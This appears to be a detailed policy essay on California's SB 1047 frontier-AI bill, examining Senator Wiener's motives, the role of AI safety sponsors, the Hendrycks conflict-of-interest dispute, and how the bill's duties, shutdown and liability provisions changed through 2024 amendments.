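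The funding is real, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A donor can support both housing and AI safety without anyone in the housing movement asking a senator to write an AI bill, and Ball does not identify anyone who did. Wiener also had his own reasons to favor housing.

Ball argues more convincingly that in early 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, politicians felt they had to do something, and nearly all the groups working on AI policy were worried about catastrophe. Legislators listened to these groups partly because, he wrote, "they were the only ones who showed up". In Washington, by contrast, the Senate held forums from the fall of 2023 with more than 150 participants, including skeptics, and its working group largely advised against rushing to impose strict rules on models. Ball thought Wiener didn't hear that kind of disagreement until it was too late.

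Wiener disputes that he was secretive or heard only one side. He told Frazier and colleagues that he had texted a link to the SB 294 outline to venture capitalists and senior people in technology, including some he expected to dislike it, and got almost no reaction. But this partly confirms Ball's account, because the skeptics mostly didn't respond, which gave the people who did more influence over what he thought the problem was.

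Wiener says he was persuaded, and the district's AI workers, the Alignment Research Center and the woman in Alexander's anecdote all fit that account. The people he chose to listen to were not a random sample of the industry. That doesn't show that the people at the salons were wrong, and they were unusually well placed to know what the labs were doing, since some of them worked there.

### California as the national regulator

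Ball's other explanation is that California's legislators see themselves as "America's regulators-in-chief". He compares this to the "Brussels Effect", in which companies follow European Union rules everywhere because running separate versions of a product costs more. He writes that Wiener wanted a "Sacramento Effect".

Plenty of evidence suggests that Wiener thinks this way. Besides complaining about Congress, he told TIME in 2023 that California's AI rules would have "a global impact". When he introduced SB 1047, his office said that California had an "indispensable role" because Congress was paralyzed. The bill would have covered any company doing business in the state, and he told Piper that a developer in Miami would have to comply unless it was willing to stop doing business in California.

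Ball goes further and says that Wiener and his colleagues believed they could regulate AI for the world "whether the federal government likes it or not". That is harder to reconcile with Wiener's acceptance that Congress can override state law. In *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), an interview published the same month as Ball's article, Frazier asked Wiener whether progress in Congress might make him pause, since OpenAI had endorsed three federal bills. Wiener answered that supporting a bill does not get it passed, and that federal work on AI safety might go backwards if Donald Trump won the election. The three bills concerned money for the federal AI Safety Institute, AI education and a research resource, so none was an obvious replacement for SB 1047. In February 2026 Wiener suggested that SB 53 would make a suitable federal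 standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

Wiener had held this view of California since at least 2018, when he wrote the net neutrality law. It helps explain why he thought a state senator could do something about frontier AI. But it would have justified a state bill on almost any technology, so it does not explain why he picked catastrophic risk over the other things people wanted California to regulate.

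### Political ambition

Wiener was thinking about higher office well before SB 1047 reached the governor. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) described him that June as "eyeing" Congress, and Alexander repeated talk that he would likely run against Nancy Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat. When he did run, he campaigned on his AI record. His campaign's *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026) called him the first American legislator to prove he could "take on Big Tech" and pass sweeping AI guardrails. By October, AI regulation was enough of an issue in the race that KQED's *San Francisco Is Ground Zero for AI* (2026) examined how the candidates would approach it.

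But a politician who wanted only to get to Congress could have chosen a safer issue. Ball, who is no admirer of Wiener, identified the main problem with ambition as a motive. SB 1047 had alienated the technology community, which he called "arguably the most important interest group" for someone who wanted to represent San Francisco in Congress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill, and Wiener's existing relationships in the industry did not protect him from its anger, as The Nation (2024) reported. Pelosi also opposed the bill.

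The objection is weaker for 2023, because Wiener did not expect the fight. He told Frazier and colleagues that he had expected a typical technology bill, which would meet some opposition, go through some negotiation, and then pass or fail. He therefore can't be said to have accepted the fight on principle. He may have thought that he could become known for AI safety and keep his friends in the industry.

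By July 2024, Wiener knew the dispute over SB 1047 was bitter. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that he compared it to the feud between the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. He continued anyway, permanently lost some supporters, and introduced SB 53 after SB 1047 was vetoed. This is evidence that he believed in the cause, though it isn't conclusive. Dropping the bill would have made him look weak, and the polls gave him a selfish reason to continue. He also kept some support in the industry, and some wealthy technology leaders later backed his run for Congress.

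A milder form of ambition fits the facts better. Wiener likes subjects that other legislators have neglected, as he said of housing, and his office described SB 294 as "among the first attempts at broad regulation of AI". Being among the first would have appealed both to a senator who wanted to make a name for himself and to one who was sincerely worried about the technology, and Wiener could easily have been both.

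## How much of SB 1047 came from AI safety groups?

Wiener published the main ideas of SB 1047 in September 2023, before he asked any outside group to sponsor a bill. AI safety advocates then supplied much of the technical detail, according to one of them. Critics said that the Center for AI Safety had written the bill, and that Wiener trusted its advice because the same donors funded the Center and the housing movement. They also accused him of listening to only one side.

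### The outline of September 2023

TIME reported that SB 294, the outline, was less than three pages long. It targeted developers whose models took more than a certain amount of computing power to train. Each would give the state a plan explaining which dangers it was testing for, how it meant to improve the tests, what it would do if it saw warning signs, and when it would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new abilities. A reviewing body would assess the plans and audit companies where necessary. Developers who failed to take appropriate precautions would be liable for harm from misuse or accidents. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, and the state would build CalCompute.

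Wiener told TIME that legislators still had to settle the compute threshold and whether liability should fall on companies or individual employees. He admitted that no state agency could enforce such a law "tomorrow", and said Governor Newsom would ultimately decide whether to expand an existing agency or create a new one. The plan was to have the full text ready by January 2024.

If Wiener recruited his sponsors only after publishing SB 294, they probably didn't give him the idea. But people who worried about AI did help him arrive at it, since his office had consulted the Alignment Research Center.

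### The three sponsors

Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gave the fullest account of what happened next. He was speaking in August 2024 on 80,000 Hours, a podcast aligned with effective altruism and friendly to the bill. Calvin said that Wiener became interested in AI risk by talking to people in San Francisco, published the intent bill, and then looked for organizations to help turn it into detailed legislation. Wiener contacted the Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which put "additional technical meat on the bones".

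Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety after finishing a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. In 2023 it had just over a dozen employees, and TIME described its work as doing research, training more people to do it, and informing policymakers. That May it published a widely noticed statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Hendrycks was also the safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

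Wiener first contacted the Center before its Action Fund existed. In May 2024, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, Calvin said that the Center created the fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help, and a charity like the Center could not do direct policy work. (Tax law does allow such charities a limited amount of lobbying.) He later told Pirate Wires, an online technology and politics publication that was hostile to the bill, that the fund came after Wiener had "approached us about being a co-sponsor". Pirate Wires concluded that Wiener contacted the Center, the Center set up the fund, and Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor. If that is right, Wiener sought out the safety group, and his contact was part of why it set up a lobbying arm.

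Encode Justice's influence on the bill's text is harder to assess. Its president and founder, Sneha Revanur, said when Wiener introduced the bill that it was "incredible to see youth input embedded in this landmark bill", but she did not say which provisions she meant. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a group of teenagers started the organization and built it into a movement of about a thousand young people in four years. Its best-documented contribution was recruiting supporters for the bill, not drafting it. Ball wrote after the veto, in a passage Alexander quotes, that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support the bill.

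Alexander also says that Economic Security came up with CalCompute, and that somebody made a deal to combine its wish list with the AI safety groups' list. His sources were anonymous supporters of the bill, and the dates make this account doubtful. CalCompute was already in SB 294, which Calvin says came out before Wiener approached the sponsors. In 2023 Wiener's office said CalCompute was modeled on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. Economic Security could have suggested the idea to Wiener earlier that year, but its director, Teri Olle, did not claim this in her statement on the bill.

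Olle said her group cared because a handful of corporations dominated the AI market and a public computing cluster would help open it up. She did not mention catastrophes. Economic Security therefore gave people a reason to support SB 1047 even if they thought AI-made bioweapons were far-fetched. It was also the sponsor with the weakest connection to the AI safety movement. Alexander, who belongs to that movement, joked that the group "isn't part of our conspiracy" and called it a generic progressive nonprofit.

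### Who wrote the text

In August 2024 Ball wrote in Pirate Wires that Hendrycks was the intellectual driving force behind SB 1047 and that the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored it, "drafting it in all but name". Pirate Wires had used almost the same phrase in July. Its main evidence was Calvin's May interview, in which he said Wiener had asked the sponsors to help flesh out the outline. It added that Hendrycks had posted a detailed defense of the bill's provisions soon after Wiener introduced it, and had testified for it on July 2. Hendrycks clearly knew the bill well, but any sponsor who had to defend it in public would have known it well too.

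In the same interview, where Ball was also a guest, Calvin said that the sponsors gave technical advice and that Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions about what went into the bill. Pirate Wires quoted the remark but dismissed it as possibly "an issue of semantics". Calvin repeated the point to 80,000 Hours in August, saying that some legislators defer heavily to their staff and outside helpers but that Wiener was "very deeply in the details".

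Calvin had an incentive to say so, since a bill looks better if an elected senator controls it than if a lobby does. But neither Ball nor Pirate Wires offers a draft, an email or a witness that contradicts him.

The outline had no compute threshold. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis from that April, describes a version of the bill that set one at 10^26 operations. Calvin said that this number matched President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, and that the bill covered the same three categories of risk as the order. These parts of the bill therefore had a public source, regardless of who drafted them. The outline had mentioned only "a reviewing body", while the April version created a new office, the Frontier Model Division, and gave it a long list of duties. None of the participants has said who proposed the office.

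The threshold also raises a problem for Ball's account. He writes that earlier in 2024 the Center had proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations. If so, SB 1047's initial threshold was a thousand times higher than the one its supposed authors had proposed. Calvin said that many people in AI safety would have preferred a licensing system, government testing or strict liability (under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful). The bill had none of these. Wiener's office may have turned the stronger ideas down, or the Center may have asked only for what it thought could pass.

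Ball's phrase also makes a common practice sound irregular, since sponsors of California bills often supply language for them. It is quite possible that the Center wrote many of SB 1047's technical clauses and that Wiener's staff reviewed and changed them. We would need the drafts to establish how many clauses the Center wrote and how much the staff changed them.

### What the shared donors prove

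Ball gives the longest version of the argument about money. It runs roughly like this:

1. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Ball calls the "money arm" of effective altruism, was the first institution to fund the YIMBY movement. By late 2023 it had given the movement about $5 million. California YIMBY had received $500,000 of this by the time it sponsored Wiener's SB 10, the 2021 law on ten-unit buildings.
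2. Open Philanthropy also gave the Center for AI Safety nearly $10 million.
3. When Wiener wanted to regulate AI, he turned to Hendrycks and the Center, which drafted the bill.
4. Wiener had therefore been in contact with effective altruists for years, and it is no surprise that he shares their position on AI.

The sums are Ball's own. He cites Wikipedia for the claim that Open Philanthropy was the movement's first institutional funder. Pirate Wires gave about the same figure for the Center a month earlier, but it also published Ball, so it is not really independent confirmation. The grants are still the easiest part of the argument to check, because Open Philanthropy routinely publishes them.

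The money Ball describes went to an organization that sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills and to another that later sponsored his AI bill. None of it went to Wiener. Even if all of Ball's figures are right, they don't show that anyone used the housing connection to interest Wiener in AI.

Ball's article also leaves out two of the bill's three sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security. Economic Security in particular does not fit the view that the bill came entirely from effective altruists.

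A simpler explanation for the overlap between the two movements is that the same kind of person tends to like both. On The Cognitive Revolution, Calvin described himself as critical of unnecessary regulation and a fan of housing reform who also wanted to change how the Food and Drug Administration works. Wiener could easily have got along with someone like that without a donor in common. But this also supports Ball's argument a little, because a senator who already agrees with people about housing may well give them a more generous hearing on AI, and may not notice how few others he has heard from.

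The grants probably mattered in a more ordinary way, by paying for staff. A nonprofit that has received $10 million can hire researchers and a policy lawyer, who can help when a senator's office calls. Skeptics of AI regulation had far more money in total, but if Ball is right that only the safety groups showed up, the skeptics spent little of it in 2023 on explaining frontier models to state legislators. Open Philanthropy may therefore have influenced SB 1047 without anyone there speaking to Wiener about it.

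### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

On July 19, 2024, while SB 1047 was in the Assembly, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Hendrycks could profit from a law his own organization had helped to write. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for finding security risks in AI models, and it launched publicly that month. The bill required outside audits of large models, and Gray Swan's first products, Shade and Cygnet, looked well suited to companies that would have to show they had tested their models.

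Hendrycks replied that the bill's auditors would work like an accounting firm, asking "did you actually do the stuff you said you did" rather than judging whether the testing was good enough. He said that Gray Swan did not intend to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that an auditor still needs data, which a tool like Shade could supply, and that developers might buy Gray Swan's services to meet the bill's testing requirements even if the company never audited anyone. It also pointed out that Hendrycks had called himself an adviser, while the company's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

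Pirate Wires first said that the Frontier Model Division would choose the auditors, which would have given a well-connected company a large advantage, but later withdrew the claim. However, the version of the bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in April did have the division accredit outside parties to certify that developers were following its standards. It was therefore reasonable to worry that the law would create a market for approved compliance firms, even if the bill no longer worked that way by July.

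Six days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it took no position on SB 1047, would not design products for the bill's audits, and did not depend on the bill for its business. Fortune (2024) reported in November that Hendrycks had also promised on X to give up his stake.

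Hendrycks announced that he would divest, but that doesn't prove he did. Alexander wrote after the veto that Hendrycks "gave away ~$20 million in AI company equity" because of the accusation, which suggests that he followed through. But Alexander is an ally, and much of his article comes from anonymous supporters of the bill.

Hendrycks did have a potential conflict. He held a stake in Gray Swan, an AI security company, while the Center was promoting a bill that would have made AI developers spend more on security. The likely gain was smaller than Pirate Wires implied, because SB 1047 covered only a handful of developers, while Gray Swan wanted customers of every size. Pirate Wires also did not identify a clause that Hendrycks had written or changed to benefit the company. He had publicly expressed concern about AI well before the company was announced, and someone who mainly wanted to make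 money from AI could have found an easier way than a state bill that most of the industry opposed. Giving up the stake removed any future incentive, but it did not show whether the stake had influenced his advice before July.

### Whether Wiener consulted his opponents

During the fight over SB 1047, critics accused Wiener of working with a closed circle. In October 2025, Frazier and colleagues asked him about the complaint that "cloak and dagger" sessions had heard from only one side of the safety debate. Wiener called this "conspiracy-brain". He said his office had texted the 2023 outline to investors and technology executives and had also sent around a draft of SB 1047 before introducing it. Some of the recipients later opposed the bill. By his account, some never really responded and others said it looked reasonable. He would not name them.

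Wiener's office announced the outline in a press release, and TIME interviewed him about it. GovTech carried a newspaper report, *California Bill Could Create Agency to Regulate AI*, and the law firm Akin wrote a note for its clients. An investment firm interested in California politics could have read the proposal almost five months before the bill appeared. Wiener's word is the only evidence for the text messages and the early draft. An opponent who received the draft could confirm or dispute his account, but Wiener has made that difficult by not naming the recipients.

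Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 and remembers the first three months as "like silence", until a few prominent accounts on X attacked it. This is true of the public debate but less true of the legislature. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for its April 2 hearing already listed a coalition of industry associations and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, as opponents. The industry's lobbyists had noticed the bill within two months, even if the investors and engineers who later led the campaign against it had not.

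The evidence of contact is better from then on. In May, Wiener's office contacted the host of The Cognitive Revolution to say that there would be many chances to amend the bill, and the host invited listeners to send ideas he could take to Wiener. On July 1, Wiener wrote to Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's loudest critics, about its public comments. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 that it was confident he meant to protect Californians, but that the bill would not do so and would hold back innovation. Wiener changed the bill substantially in response to some of his opponents.

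Frazier's question was mainly about the earlier period, when Wiener and the sponsors were deciding what kind of bill to write. Even if Wiener's account of the drafts is accurate, the two sides did not take part on equal terms. The Center for AI Safety helped write the bill over several months, while a future opponent might have received a finished draft and a request for comments. People who are sent a draft can object to a definition or a number, but by then it is late to argue that the state should regulate how people use AI and leave the models alone, as many of the critics believed. Wiener can fairly answer that he raised that choice with them in September 2023 and hardly anyone wrote back.

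## What would SB 1047 have required, and how did it change during 2024?

SB 1047's first full text appeared on February 7, 2024, and by April 16 the California State Legislature had printed three amended versions. Every version required developers to test the largest models and plan against catastrophe. The amendments changed who counted as a developer, how much developers had to promise, and when the state could punish developers.

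### The February text

The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or likely to perform about as well as such a model on common benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), regardless of cost. It defined a developer as anyone who creates, owns or "otherwise has responsibility for" a model, with exceptions for cloud platforms, end users and people building applications on somebody else's model.

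The duties came in this order:

1. Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability", such as making it significantly easier to build a mass-casualty weapon. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes that other people might make to the model later.
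2. If it could make the determination, it certified this to the state under penalty of perjury, and most of the other duties fell away.
3. If it couldn't, it could still train the model, but first it had to guard the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, follow government and industry guidance, and write a safety and security protocol. It could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
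4. After training, it had to test the model and see whether it could make the determination now.
5. If it still couldn't, it could release the model only with reasonable safeguards against misuse, and not at all if an unreasonable risk remained. A senior officer then had to certify every year that the company was complying.

As a shortcut in the first step, a developer could have made the determination if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than one that already had a determination. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours.

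The certifications would have gone to a new Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. The division would have published summaries of them, issued safety standards, advised the attorney general on possible violations and charged developers fees to cover its costs. It would also have appointed a committee to advise the governor on when an AI danger might justify declaring a state of emergency.

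The attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. On $100 million of such costs, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. A court could also have ordered a company to delete the model, but only if there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety. That limit did not apply to fines, so a company could have been fined for a faulty certification even if its model never hurt anyone.

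SB 1047 would have protected employees from retaliation for reporting violations to the attorney general. Cloud companies would have had to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and keep the records for seven years. Cloud companies and developers would also have had to publish uniform prices, which Economic Security California Action wanted in order to protect startups. The Department of Technology would have hired consultants to create CalCompute, but only if the legislature funded it in the budget.

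For its April hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee set out many objections from a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce. One was that the bill created a "perpetual catch-22", because developers couldn't test a model before it existed and couldn't train it without certifying it first. The committee answered that this misread the bill. Developers only had to decide whether they could certify a model, and the committee expected that most could not and would follow the bill's protocol requirements instead. But it conceded that the guidance developers had to follow was "arguably overly vague", and that the bill used the word "reasonable" so often that companies might not know what it required.

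### The $100 million test

The coalition also criticized the definition of a covered model, saying that the threshold would be obsolete within a year and that a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. The Senate committee questioned the benchmark clause, asking who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to clarify the definition.

At the launch, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that startups would have no new duties. The February text did not guarantee this, because a startup could have crossed the threshold for far less than $100 million if computation got cheaper.

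By June 5 Wiener had added the $100 million cost test, based on average cloud prices when training began, and the benchmark clause was gone. The Assembly's privacy committee, which heard the bill on June 18, then let the state adjust the computation figure starting in 2027 but left the dollar figure to the legislature, except to account for inflation. The committee admitted that if models of that size became cheap and turned out to be dangerous, legislators would have to pass another law to cover them.

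The committee thought the cost test dealt with the worry about startups, and it mostly did, since very few startups spend $100 million on one training run. The trade associations stayed opposed. One of them, the Chamber of Progress, had argued in the spring that the bill would entrench the biggest companies because it treated models built on an existing model more leniently than entirely new ones. The cost test weakened this argument too, because a startup could now train a new model without any duties if the computing cost less than $100 million, but a startup that could afford a larger run would have had the same duties as Google.

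### Who answers for a modified model

Developers often adapt an existing model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. The February version of the bill counted any modified copy of a covered model as a "derivative", however extensive the changes, and required the original developer to guard against its misuse. The trade associations said this covered "any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users" and went further than any other country's law.

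By June 5, Wiener had amended the bill so that a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the computation used to train the original would no longer count as a derivative. The privacy committee replaced the percentage with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who did that much fine-tuning would become the developer of a new covered model and take on all of a developer's duties.

The committee was not happy with its own figure for fine-tuning. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications that put the original training of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, at 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By these figures, the original training used about 65 million times as much text as it took to start changing the model. If someone else made a safe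 model dangerous with a tiny fraction of the permitted fine-tuning, the bill would still have held the original developer responsible. The committee doubted that any company could guarantee against that. It had no better number, so it gave the state the power to revise this one from 2027.

In August Wiener also added a cost test for fine-tuning. People who fine-tuned a model would become developers only if the computation cost more than $10 million, and no agency could change that amount. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a sponsor's account that presents every change favorably, Calvin says the change protected the open-source ecosystem, because people often don't know how much fine-tuning others did on a model before they downloaded it. Under the new wording, only their own fine-tuning counted.

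This helped startups and researchers much more than it helped the companies that release models, because those companies were still responsible for copies that smaller users had changed.

### Shutting down a model that anyone can copy

Open-source models, also called open models, have weights that anyone can download, run and change. The shutdown duty worried the people who make and use these models more than any other provision. The February text defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the possession of "a person", without saying which person. Read literally, this would have required developers to be able to switch off copies on strangers' machines, which is impossible once the weights are public.

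The June 5 version limited the shutdown duty to computers controlled by the original developer or by a cloud operator, and excluded models obtained under certain standard licenses. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret", and the privacy committee rewrote it. A shutdown now meant stopping the training, the model, and any derivatives the developer controlled. The committee said the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain a kill switch.

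The earlier wording still had a small gap because it applied the phrase about control only to derivatives. The final text from the California State Legislature applied the phrase to the model as well, as critics had asked.

### Where the Assembly made the bill stricter

The Assembly privacy committee tightened the bill in several places, though people usually describe the 2024 amendments as concessions to industry. Its largest change was to abolish the "limited duty exemption", the bill's name by then for the positive safety determination, which the Senate had kept. The committee agreed with the Chamber of Commerce that it was confusing to ask developers to certify a model before it existed. Abolishing the exemption made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model now had to write a protocol and assess the risks.

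The committee also fixed some careless drafting:

- Developers had to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model. The committee looked the word up in a dictionary and decided that it might only require them to try. It substituted a plain prohibition.
- The bill exempted derivatives from most duties without saying who had to own them. A developer could therefore have copied its own model onto other machines and called the copy a derivative. The committee made developers responsible for both.
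- The bill ignored harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. By that logic, the committee noted, a robot on a stabbing spree might not count because its creator could have picked up a knife. It replaced this with a narrower exception for information that was already public.

The June amendments also made outside audits compulsory, requiring a certificate from an accredited auditor starting in 2028. The earlier text had made audits optional, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had told the Senate committee that large companies "should not be grading their own homework". The final text replaced the certificate with an annual audit starting in 2026.

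Whistleblower protection also grew. The first version covered employees who reported violations. The final version added contractors and unpaid advisers, and protected reports that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Companies would have had to set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give each person who made one a monthly update.

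### The August changes

Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July asking for changes, and he announced the largest set of amendments on August 15. Calvin credits the amendments to conversations with "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders" but doesn't say which company prompted which change, so it would be wrong to attribute them all to Anthropic.

SB 1047 would originally have created a Frontier Model Division, which some critics thought would be needless bureaucracy. Wiener removed it and gave its three most important jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computation thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. His amendments kept the supervisory Board of Frontier Models, which the Assembly had added in June, and expanded it from five members to nine. The board would have had to approve the agency's rules, but it would have had no regulatory staff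 of its own. Its members could have no financial interest in the companies it regulated.

**Perjury.** Amendments replaced the certifications with "statements of compliance", which would go to the attorney general without the threat of a perjury charge. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that the change responded to fears that the state would misuse criminal penalties, and that only civil penalties for false statements remained. Calvin gives a more careful account, writing that the bill created no new crime but that existing law on giving false documents to a public agency still applied.

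**Enforcement before harm.** Critics feared that the state would punish companies for technical violations. Under the amended bill, a developer faced a civil penalty only if its violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred, although Calvin notes that California courts grant one only against a threat of irreparable injury. The bill also no longer named deletion and full shutdown as remedies. If a company had never written a protocol, the state could have sued to make it write one but probably could not have fined it.

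Until August, SB 1047 required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This sounded like a promise about the outcome, and developers said nobody could foresee everything a model might do. In August the standard became "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence cases.

Several smaller amendments came at the same time. Wiener dropped the uniform-pricing rule after startups and larger companies objected. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, but had to record the tests they ran before release. CalCompute moved toward the University of California. The university could accept private donations for it, despite a warning from the Future of Life Institute that the donors would probably be the companies the bill regulated. The February text had required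 the state to create CalCompute, but the final text required only a plan for it.

Two of the August changes added requirements for companies. Developers would have had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, instead of sending them privately to the division. Auditors would have been subject to binding rules, and to fines if they knowingly misrepresented their findings.

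The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill while making it more likely to pass the Assembly. A week later, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh ...", according to the site techyes. The letter fell short of a clear endorsement, but it came from the head of a company that the bill would have regulated.

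The trade associations still opposed the bill after the amendments. On August 23 CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, published a coalition letter in which it acknowledged that the amendments had dealt with perjury and the timing of training, but argued that they failed to address "the vast majority of the bill's core concerns", above all the liability of developers who release open models. The amendments seem to have satisfied a company that already tested its models for dangerous abilities, but not the groups that didn't want this kind of law at all.

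### Liability after a disaster

Suppose someone gets precise instructions from a covered model for a cyberattack on the power grid, and the attack causes $800 million in damage. Under the final text, the attorney general could sue the developer but would have to prove several things.

The state would first have to show that the model caused the harm or materially enabled it. The harm would not count if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the same instructions elsewhere. In August, Wiener added the reference to an ordinary person so that a company couldn't excuse its model by pointing to obscure scientific papers that only a specialist could put together.

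The state would then have to show that the developer had broken one of its duties, most likely the duty to take reasonable care, and, to collect a penalty, that this violation had caused the damage. A disaster alone would not be enough. The text listed four matters for the court to weigh, none of them decisive:

- how good the developer's safety and security protocol was;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
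- how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risk.

The developer's defense would therefore have rested largely on its own records. It would have had to keep its protocol and test results for as long as the model was in use plus five years, with enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. If the records showed that the company had tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks, found that it helped little, and installed sensible safeguards, the company could have won even after an $800 million loss. A company that had skipped tests its own protocol promised would have had a very weak defense. The comparison with other companies would have pushed developers to keep up with their most careful rivals, but it would have done little if the whole industry was careless.

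If the developer lost, the civil penalty could not exceed 10 percent of the market price of the computation used in training, or 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $150 million of computation, the maximum for a first violation would be $15 million, less than 2 percent of the damage in this example. The attorney general could also recover monetary and punitive damages, which were the larger threat because the bill did not cap them. A developer could not use a contract to shift the liability to its customers, and courts could disregard subsidiaries that a company had set up to avoid paying.

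Only the attorney general could have sued under SB 1047, so victims would have had to rely on existing negligence law, which the bill did not change. The published protocols and audit reports might have given victims' lawyers useful evidence.

### A worked example

Under the final text, a company that spent $150 million on computation to train a model, using just over 10^26 operations, would meet both the cost and computation tests and count as the model's developer. If a startup then fine-tuned a copy for $4 million, it would not become a developer, because the computation would have to cost more than $10 million. If it later fine-tuned the copy for $20 million, it would become a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and those operations cost more than $10 million.

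If the startup pays the same price for computation as the company did, $4 million buys about 2.7 × 10^24 operations. This meets neither test, so the startup has no duties.

The $20 million run passes the cost test, but the money buys only about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, less than half the required amount. The two runs together come to only 1.6 × 10^25. The startup is therefore still not a developer, and the modified copy is a "covered model derivative" for which the original company has to take reasonable care. At this price, the startup would have to spend $45 million before responsibility passed to it.

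Whether the startup would become the developer of a new covered model depends on the price of computation. If the company's $150 million bought at least 2.25 × 10^26 operations, the startup's $20 million would buy at least 3 × 10^25 at the same rate. The startup would then be the developer, and would need its own protocol, tests and annual audit.

In August, Wiener added the $10 million test to the definition of a derivative as well as the definition of a developer, which looks like a drafting mistake. Fine-tuned copies count as derivatives only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this means the $4 million copy is neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, unless the startup also combines it with other software. Wiener probably did not mean to release the original company from responsibility for the copy, since the June version had no such gap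 and Calvin, in explaining the change, mentioned only sparing the people who do the fine-tuning.

A court might well have closed the gap, since the bill required judges to interpret it liberally in line with its purpose. The original company would have faced legal risk either way. Its protocol had to cover the risk that others would modify the model, and the attorney general could have argued that the original model "materially enabled" any harm the cheap copy caused.

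### Testing the open-source objection

The critics argued that a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control over it. Others can remove its safeguards or train it for new purposes, and the developer can't monitor them or recall the model. If the law held developers responsible for what others did with their models, the critics said, no sensible company would release a large open model, and the startups and academics who build on such models would suffer even though the law didn't regulate them.

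This argument is strong when applied to the February text. A developer could have escaped most of the duties only if it could rule out hazardous capabilities that might appear after outside experts modified the model. Otherwise, it would have had to be able to shut down every copy, so it could not have published the weights. It would also have needed reasonable safeguards to stop anyone from using the model to create a derivative that caused critical harm. A developer that published its weights could therefore have complied only if its model was plainly harmless. The bill would also have created an advisory committee to support open-source AI, but the committee would not have eased these requirements.

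The final text is much less demanding of developers. The shutdown duty covers only what the developer controls, anyone who rebuilds the model at great expense becomes responsible for the result, and the developer must take reasonable care rather than give assurances. Harm doesn't count if the model did not materially contribute to it. Calvin gives the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The coalition's August claim that developers would be liable for "any potential harm" from models built on theirs is therefore wrong about the final text.

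But part of the objection still applies to the final text, which made no exception for open developers. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for suspicious users and fix problems after release. An open developer can do none of this to the copies it has given away, but it would still have had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm. Any competent developer knows that users can remove safeguards, so if tests showed that the model without them could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would probably have had to keep the weights private.

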